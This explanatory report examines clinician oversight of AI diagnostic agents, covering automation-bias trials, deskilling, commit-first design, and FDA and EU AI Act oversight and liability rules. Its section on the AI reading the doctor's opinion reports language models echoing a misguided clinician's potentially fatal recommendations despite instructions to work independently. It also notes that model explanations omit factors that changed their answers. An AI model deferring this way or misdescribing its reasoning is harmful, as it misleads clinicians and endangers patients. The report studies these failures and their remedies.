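*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that is closer to clinical work. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for one group and no errors for the other. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and the group with faulty suggestions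 scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

So neither the training nor the freedom to ignore ChatGPT fully protected them. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, which presumably raises scores, so part of the gap may reflect the help that the group given bad advice missed, rather than harm from the errors. Separating the two effects would take a third group with no AI.

Experience seems to offer some protection. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, used an AI that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, laypeople's accuracy fell by about 21%, while the physicians' held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical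 students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions, and found that explanations improved the decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice* describes an earlier experiment in which 27% of radiologists misdiagnosed after inaccurate advice, compared with 41% of less experienced physicians.

This makes skill loss a more serious concern. If experience lets a doctor reject a wrong answer, losing skill would make her easier to mislead, and a junior who has always worked with an agent may never learn to reject one. Some of the physicians in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* worried that they might forget what they knew and that younger colleagues might never develop their own judgement.

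Trials like these last about an hour, so they can't show whether doctors become less careful over time. They also contain far more errors than a good agent would make. Participants who notice one serious error will probably read the next suggestion more carefully, whereas a GP whose agent is wrong once in 50 patients gets few such reminders.

### Colonoscopy after three months with AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. Trials have generally found that it raises the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

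Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to this software performed without it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it was switched on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

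The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found them in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

It is less certain that AI caused the drop. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients were slightly younger, and more of them were men. The association with AI remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the patients probably differed in other ways too. She also points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking for growths as they withdrew the camera, which can affect how many they find.

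The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. Doctors may have missed mainly less serious growths, although the study was too small to rule out a change in how many serious ones they found. Another study of long-term use suggests that deskilling did not occur, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls its results reassuring.

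Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less thoroughly because they had come to expect the software to mark anything important. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over 27 years. A reminder might fix less thorough searching, whereas lost skill would need retraining.

The study is only indirect evidence about agents. Spotting a growth on a video depends on vision and attention, while checking an agent's work also requires knowing what the record should contain. No one seems to have measured how well clinicians diagnose without an agent after months of working with one.

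### Asking for the doctor's view first

In a *commit-first design*, the clinician records her own assessment before she sees the AI's. In the constructed case, the GP would write "clot or heart failure, in bed most of last week" before reading the agent's argument for heart failure. Her view would then be on record, and she would have to decide to change it.

Many doctors like to work this way. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of the physicians who tried a decision support system preferred to finish their own assessment first and then use the recommendation to question it. The skin study also supports the design. Columbia DBMI reports that clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgement were more likely to defer to it.

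*From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that varied whether physicians could see the AI's analysis before or only after giving their own. Seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each had an hour to work on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians could read its analysis from the start. In the clinician-first group, 43 physicians wrote their own answers, pasted them into the system with the case, and then kept or revised them. In both groups, the system could also produce a table that compared its analysis with the physician's and critiqued each diagnosis. Other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

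| Measure | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Enjoyed working with the tool | 96% | 98% |
| Went beyond the required input to question or discuss | 24 of 27 | 29 of 43 |

The clinician-first group had scored 75% before seeing the AI. The three-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Even in the clinician-first group, the score for those parts fell in 8% of cases after the physician consulted the AI.

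This looks like evidence against commit-first design, but the AI in the trial was very good, with an average score of 87% on its own. When an AI is usually right, any arrangement that makes doctors defer to it more will tend to raise their scores. Take the cases where doctor and AI disagree and one of them is right. If the AI is right in a share *p* of these, and the doctor ends up with the AI's answer in a share *d*, she is right in

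d × p + (1 − d) × (1 − p)

Suppose doctors take the AI's answer in 80% of disagreements when they see it first and in 60% when they commit to their own answer first. If the AI is right in 84% of disagreements, doctors who see its answer first end up correct in 70% of them, and those who commit first in 57%. If the AI is right in only 30%, the figures are 38% and 46%. If it is right in 50%, the order makes no difference.

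The formula assumes that the clinician defers equally often to right and wrong answers. Commit-first design is supposed to make her more selective, and a trial can test that only by counting how often she defers to each. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and didn't report those counts.

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two orders. Its agent, PULSE, proposes diagnoses, searches the medical literature for evidence on each, and revises its list. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormone-related cases alone, then revised their answers after reading PULSE's output. Another three junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) had PULSE's output from the start.

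Both groups did much better than comparable physicians working alone. The five who diagnosed first put the correct diagnosis at the top in 47.6% to 56.1% of cases, and the six who had the AI, PULSE, throughout did so in 45.1% to 62.2%. Surprisingly, the results of those who diagnosed first correlated more strongly with PULSE's, at 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 in the other group.

The correlation presumably compares which cases the physician and the AI each got right, so it would count two different wrong diagnoses as agreement. The groups were also tiny, and the paper doesn't describe random assignment. Still, the result is a warning that a physician who has committed to an answer may treat the AI's answer as a correction. Answering first didn't fully protect the physicians in the CORA study either, especially when a wrong answer came with a citation that seemed to support it.

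Committing first takes time. The clinician-first group needed 57 seconds more per case, a difference that might be due to chance, or 92 seconds more after the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions. Over 25 patients, that would add 24 to 38 minutes to the GP's day. But the study used written exam cases rather than consultations, and the GP usually forms a view anyway, so the extra work might be only the typing. If she writes one line in 15 seconds, that adds about six minutes a day.

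### When the AI reads the doctor's opinion

Commit-first design can also bias the AI's answer toward the clinician's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the clinician-first group pasted their own answers into the system before it gave its analysis. The system had instructions to work independently, but in a sample of 58 cases, its output included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. This may partly explain why the AI-first group did better on final decisions, since those physicians received an opinion formed independently of their own.

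Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this effect in simulations with 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model analysed a case alone, then reanalysed it with either an expert's view attached or that of a misguided clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis and recommended harmful next steps. The researchers again told the models to do their own analysis.

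With the expert's view, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, although some of that gain was copying. With the misguided view, they included it 5.4 points less often. The drop ranged from almost none for Gemini 3 Pro to 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

The models also repeated misguided recommendations that expert raters had judged could cause death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of them, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest setting repeated 11.1%. These models are no longer the newest, and the clinicians were simulated, so the rates may not apply to current products. Still, a doctor who asks for a second opinion risks getting her own opinion back in more confident language and taking it as confirmation.

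One simple remedy is to tell the model that the clinician is unsure. In the three models in which Lopez and colleagues tested it, this recovered the accuracy lost to misguided input and kept the benefit of expert input. Another remedy is to run the same case 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the runs. On average, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal recommendations from 32.1% to 5.3%.

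A simpler fix is for the GP and the agent to form their opinions separately before either sees the other's. The constructed agent needs only 30 seconds, so it could finish while the GP is writing her own line, and the software could then show both together. The software would have to pass the GP's facts to the agent at once but hold back her opinions. The agent needs "in bed most of last week" to assess the risk of a clot properly, but it shouldn't see "probably heart failure" until it has reached its own conclusion. After that, her view is useful because the agent can look for evidence against it.

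### Making people stop and think

Commit-first design is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means building an interface that makes people think before they can accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues brought the idea to AI advice from research on diagnostic errors in medicine. Their 199 online participants chose ingredient swaps to lower the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

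These designs reduced over-reliance more than showing the suggestion with an explanation did, and they worked better for people who enjoy demanding thinking. But participants gave the poorest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A hospital that chooses software by how much its doctors like it could therefore end up with the version that protects patients least. Dislike isn't inevitable, though. Nearly all of the physicians who committed to an answer first in the tool-to-teammate trial enjoyed using the system, but they had volunteered for an AI study and didn't have patients waiting.

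Few clinical trials have tested cognitive forcing against wrong advice. The closest is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with training in AI evaluated six cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, a score and a red, amber or green light. The light was based on ratings from three other language models.

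The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. That is encouraging, but the physicians may not have judged more for themselves. The lights gave them the opinion of three more AIs, and they could have scored higher by relying on that opinion instead of ChatGPT's. The trial also can't separate the effect of the lights from the effect of the benchmark figure.

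The light is also a nudge rather than a forcing function, since a physician could ignore it. A green light might even reduce checking. If all four models lack last week's creatinine and so make the same wrong kidney estimate, the light will still be green.

Clinicians can also start responding to forcing automatically. After a few hundred breathless patients, a GP who has to type a diagnosis before she can continue may type "heart failure" without thinking, much as she may approve requests without reading them. The German breast-screening software partly avoided this because radiologists gave only the opinion they would have given anyway. A GP's agent could likewise wait until she enters a diagnosis in the record and interrupt only if it strongly disagreed.

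### Practice without the agent

None of these designs helps if the doctor no longer has the skill to form a judgement. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. For a GP, this could mean handling some patients without the agent.

The colonoscopy study suggests that regularly working without AI may not be enough to preserve a doctor's skill. After the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it (648, compared with 734 with AI), yet adenoma detection in those examinations fell. If AI caused the fall, the unaided work didn't prevent it. But routine examinations differ from deliberate practice, in which doctors work on a specific skill and get prompt feedback on their mistakes. In routine work, a doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't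 find out that day.

Planted errors can give clinicians feedback on which mistakes they miss. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of bags. A GP who sees 25 patients a day, 220 days a year, sees 5,500 patients annually. If her agent makes an error with one patient in 500, she encounters about 11 real errors a year and may never learn about most of them. If she spends ten minutes a week reviewing five archived runs, two of which contain a planted error, she encounters 88 planted errors in 44 weeks and learns immediately which ones she missed.

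In a practice session, however, she would know that errors were likely, and she might still relax on an ordinary afternoon. Such practice also trains people to catch errors that somebody thought to plant. Bainbridge similarly noted that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

Medical schools have begun to try such exercises. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* describes a randomised trial that exposed students to plausible errors from a language model. Its 111 participants hadn't yet started clinical training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a chatbot. It would take years of follow-up to learn whether these exercises make students better at checking AI's work once they are doctors.

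### If the AI does better alone

All of these measures assume that the doctor's judgement improves the result. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives reason to doubt this. In its randomised trial with 50 physicians, access to a language model didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources. Physicians with access to the model often failed to use its better answers.

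Later results have narrowed the gap without reversing it. Everett and colleagues used the same cases as Goh and colleagues, and found that physicians improved significantly with AI. They credit the collaborative design, and they may be right, but their physicians also had more experience with such tools, and the comparison is between separate trials. Neither group outscored the AI alone. All five specialists who diagnosed before reading PULSE's answer also scored below PULSE's 57.3%. These figures suggest that a hospital could make care worse by persuading its doctors to trust their own judgement more.

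A short calculation shows how good a doctor has to be. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right. Overriding a right answer turns it into an error, and overriding a wrong one helps if she replaces it with the right one. She improves on the AI only if

rate of correcting wrong answers ÷ rate of overriding right answers > a ÷ (1 − a)

To score higher than PULSE, a clinician has to be more than about 1.3 times as likely to correct one of its wrong answers as to override one of its right ones. This low threshold may be why some of the physicians who had PULSE from the start scored slightly above it, the best by about four cases in 82. Improving on a much stronger AI would be harder. If the AI is right in 90% of cases, she has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to override a right one, and at 98%, more than 49 times. A general instruction to be more sceptical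 could easily do harm.

The objection is weaker outside written cases. A case in a trial contains everything needed to solve it, because somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to write down. Everett and colleagues say that they assumed skills in questioning, examining and recording, and did not test them. In the constructed case, the AI might do better than the GP on a written summary, but a summary written from the record wouldn't mention last week's bed rest. When she overrides the agent because of something the patient has just told her, she has evidence that it lacks, and her chance of being right is much better than her average.

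An average score also doesn't show which errors occur. Two systems with the same accuracy aren't equally safe if one misses blood clots and the other confuses two mild conditions. A doctor who follows the agent on most diagnoses but reliably checks for a few dangerous ones could make care safer while barely changing the average.

The agent's performance can also fall unnoticed after an update or when it is used with a different group of patients. To measure that, a hospital needs clinicians who can still diagnose without it. They could judge a random sample of cases independently and compare their answers with the agent's and with what later happened to the patients. They wouldn't have to override the agent for every patient.

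The objection is a good reason not to ask doctors to second-guess every conclusion, but it does little to justify letting them stop judging. The GP seeing the breathless woman might reasonably leave the arithmetic to software and spend her minute asking about the past week, since she is the only one in the room who can examine the patient's legs for signs of a clot.

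## What the law expects a clinician to be able to check

A GP who leaves the arithmetic to software still signs off on the whole plan, including drug doses that depend on a kidney estimate she never opened. US and EU law describe in general terms what a doctor in her position must be able to check, but neither deals specifically with an agent that takes forty steps.

### Four criteria in American law

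The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including a good deal of medical software. In December 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion, and Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the full text. Software has to meet four criteria to escape device regulation:

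1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from a laboratory instrument or sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results in the record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
4. Its purpose includes letting her "independently review the basis" of those recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

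Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device and may need FDA clearance or approval before sale.

The constructed agent fails the first criterion because four of its steps examine images. It could pass if it read the radiologist's written report instead. Under the third criterion, FDA accepts a list of possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis if the alternatives are highly improbable. "Heart failure likely, clot less likely" is a list, but a summary that shortened it to "heart failure" would drop a diagnosis that is far from improbable. An agent that ordered treatment by itself would probably also fail the third criterion, since FDA excludes software meant to replace or direct the professional's judgement.

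### Whether a summary could pass

FDA's recommendations for the fourth criterion aren't binding, and developers may meet the statute in other ways. Applied to the breathless woman, they could look like this:

| What FDA recommends giving the professional | In the constructed case | Where it could go |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose, intended user and patients | "For GPs assessing adults with breathlessness" | Product instructions |
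| The inputs and their quality requirements | Creatinine 1.1, with its date | Summary |
| How developers built and tested the software | Which patients they tested it on, and how often it was right | Product instructions |
| How the logic applies to this patient | Which of her findings match which guideline criteria | Layer beneath the summary |
| Missing, corrupted or unexpected data | "No information on recent bed rest" | Summary |

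FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload by "prioritizing the most decision-relevant information and making additional detail available". This comes close to describing drill-down, so a summary could plausibly pass if the right supporting material is available beneath it, but a summary alone probably couldn't. In one of FDA's failing examples, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It names the patient data it used but doesn't provide the full study reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. By the same reasoning, an agent that shows only its own summary of a guideline would risk failing.

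In another of FDA's failing examples, software recommends follow-up after a mammogram. It fails partly because the doctor can't see which variables most influenced the recommendation. This failure is harder for an agent to avoid. Its log can list everything the model received, but the experiments with planted cues found that a model's explanation often leaves out something that changed its answer. FDA doesn't address whether the model's explanation would be enough, and none of its examples is an agent that plans its own steps.

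The guidance also covers the old creatinine result in principle, because FDA expects recommendations to be based on inputs that don't omit material information. But the software can warn about missing data only if it can detect that last week's result exists.

The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do. FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, but it sets no minimum for how often clinicians must open the details or catch an error. A developer might therefore meet the criterion with a well-organised lower layer of detail that hardly anyone reads.

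### Decisions that can't wait

In FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis. FDA previously placed this limit under the third criterion. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, the move leaves FDA's overall approach unchanged, and the agency still hasn't settled which decisions count as time-critical.

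For example, software that sorts patients with chronic back pain into a care pathway can fall outside device rules, but software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury can't. Software that gives a general forecast of cardiovascular events can also fall outside them, unless the forecast is for the next 24 hours. Software that issues alerts for stroke or sepsis is a device.

A possible blood clot in the lung looks closer to the urgent examples, so an agent meant for cases like the breathless woman's would probably count as a device even if it never processed an image. The developer could label it "not for emergencies", but a GP often has to assess a breathless patient before knowing whether the case is an emergency.

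FDA's reason for the limit also applies to ordinary appointments, because checking all forty steps would take longer than the average GP consultation. Yet FDA's examples that pass assume that the professional has "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines or studies behind the recommendation.

### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. An agent sold as a medical device is generally high-risk if EU device law requires a third party to assess it. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults on her own initiative may not be.

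Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
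- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Nothing in this list requires a developer to show every step. The stop button does little good when an agent finishes in thirty seconds, unless the software pauses before important actions.

Making doctors aware of automation bias, for example with a banner warning them not to over-rely on the agent, is also a weak safeguard. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT gave them faulty advice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that nobody has a clear standard for when oversight is effective, or for when an overseer has recognised the bias. Neither the FDA nor the EU sets a minimum share of errors that a system and its user must catch together.

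The duty falls on deployers as well as developers. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes that Article 26(2) makes the deployer, here the hospital or practice, responsible for overseers' competence, training, authority and support. A doctor could argue that "support" includes enough time to check, but the word doesn't specify how much.

### The dates after the 2026 Omnibus

None of this binds a clinical agent yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act and postpones its high-risk rules. According to the law firm Freshfields, the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally scheduled. The rules for standalone high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027.

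Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market before its deadline is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

Agents change often, so this exemption could be short-lived. The AMIE researchers replaced their system's underlying model halfway through a study of 100 patients. A company that launches an agent before August 2028 could lose the exemption if a swap like that counts as a significant change in design. The Commission can also limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal protection, so the final duties for medical software could differ from the current text.

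### A log for the auditor

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the developer monitor the product after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. These uses mainly serve people who look at the system's work over weeks or years.

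The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Article 12 sets a detailed minimum only for certain biometric identification systems. A developer might log every query and result or only the start and end of each run, and it is unclear how little would be enough.

Even an excellent log may not help a GP during a consultation. Suppose the breathless woman receives the wrong dose of a drug. Given a few hours, an investigator could use the log to trace the error back through step 11 to the old creatinine result in step 4. But the GP needed to see the date of that result beside the kidney estimate while the patient was in the room. The GP's summary would also make a poor audit record, because it leaves out the failed and abandoned steps that an investigator would want.

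A hospital can build both from the same log, as long as the log also includes the exact summary the doctor saw. Without that summary, an investigator will know what the agent did but not what it told the doctor.

### What a signature covers

In a typical negligence claim, a patient has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the harm. FDA's four criteria for whether software is a medical device don't set that standard. But a patient's lawyer might cite them to argue that the developer designed the agent for doctors to review the basis for its recommendations, and that this doctor didn't.

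Courts have barely begun to hear malpractice cases involving AI, and none seems to have decided whether a clinician who signs a plan vouches for every step that led to it. The arguments would probably depend on where she could have seen the error.

| Where the error was | The patient's lawyer might argue | The GP might reply |
|---|---|---|
| On the first screen: "newer creatinine result available" | She ignored a plain warning | The software showed dozens of warnings a day, most of them false |
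| In step 4, which she didn't open | The date was one click away | No competent GP reads forty steps in a consultation |
| Nowhere in the trace, because the agent never considered bed rest | Taking the history was her job | She asked, and the patient didn't mention it |

In the middle case, the unopened trace could help either side. It shows that the evidence was available, and the software may also have recorded that she approved the plan in one second. But the trace could also show that the summary gave the kidney estimate without a date or any sign of doubt, which would direct attention to the developer who designed the software and the hospital that bought it.

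If courts treated an unopened step as negligence, doctors would have a reason to open every step, whether or not they read it. The log would then show forty clicks but not whether the doctor had checked anything. But if courts never asked about the trace, a doctor who ignored an obvious reason to look at it would face no consequence.

The wording of the approval may also matter. Most GPs could not truthfully say "I have reviewed the AI's analysis", but they could say "I took the history, examined the patient and checked the dates of the blood results" if they had done those things. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give to either statement, or how it would divide responsibility between the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

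### How the public assigns blame

Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues examined how the public reacts to medical harm involving AI in two studies published in *npj Digital Public Health*. According to IMS-MRL, a Cambridge research group that took part, people were more likely to hold a hospital responsible, complain and consider legal action when a harmful error involved AI than when it involved only a human physician.

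These reactions were weaker when people saw the physician as working actively with the AI instead of just relying on it.

This could be a problem for adaptive disclosure, which directs the doctor to steps the software has selected. The doctor might catch more errors per minute this way and still look to the public like someone following instructions.

The studies concerned blame directed at hospitals, so we can't infer from them how a jury would judge an individual doctor after hearing expert evidence. Blame is also a poor measure of safety. A hospital could make its reviews look more collaborative, for example by having doctors exchange a few messages with the agent, and attract less blame without preventing any errors.

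### A duty without the means

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., *The BMJ*, 2026) argues that relying on clinicians to approve AI output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It notes that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend such review. It calls the assumption behind this review fragile, because doctors who are already short of time and attention would also have to reliably detect the errors of complex systems.

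The article opens with a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the AI's assessment, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. She can override it, but that burdens her more than agreeing would, because she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the AI is right.

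The criticism is convincing where it concerns relying on clinicians as a failsafe. Evidence from doctors given wrong advice also supports it, and a GP who reads the screen more carefully still won't find a blood result that isn't on it. A developer can test whether the agent fetches the newest result across thousands of records, and a hospital can decide how many approvals to put in a doctor's day, so the developer and the hospital should be answerable for those tasks rather than the doctor.

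Regulators still have reasons to keep the requirement. The clinician may know something that isn't in the record, and she can refuse a treatment that makes no sense for her patient. The fourth FDA criterion also gives developers a commercial reason to disclose inputs and sources, because software that doesn't meet it is regulated as a device. Without that criterion, some developers would presumably disclose less.

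Patients seem to want a clinician involved too. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that a clinician's presence raised the likelihood of choosing an AI-assisted visit by 18.4%, although accuracy mattered more than any other factor surveyed. That trust is also a reason for caution, because patients may assume the clinician has checked much more than she has.

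A hospital could also divide the responsibility explicitly. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, compared four arrangements in a randomised experiment with 105 licensed physicians in a simulated clinic. They concluded that a "dynamic" division between physician and AI may let hospitals use AI more fully without making diagnoses worse. A hospital can't decide whom a court will hold liable, but it can tell the GP what her approval is meant to cover. She might be responsible for the history, the examination and the choice of treatment, while someone else checks every month that the agent is fetching the latest creatinine.
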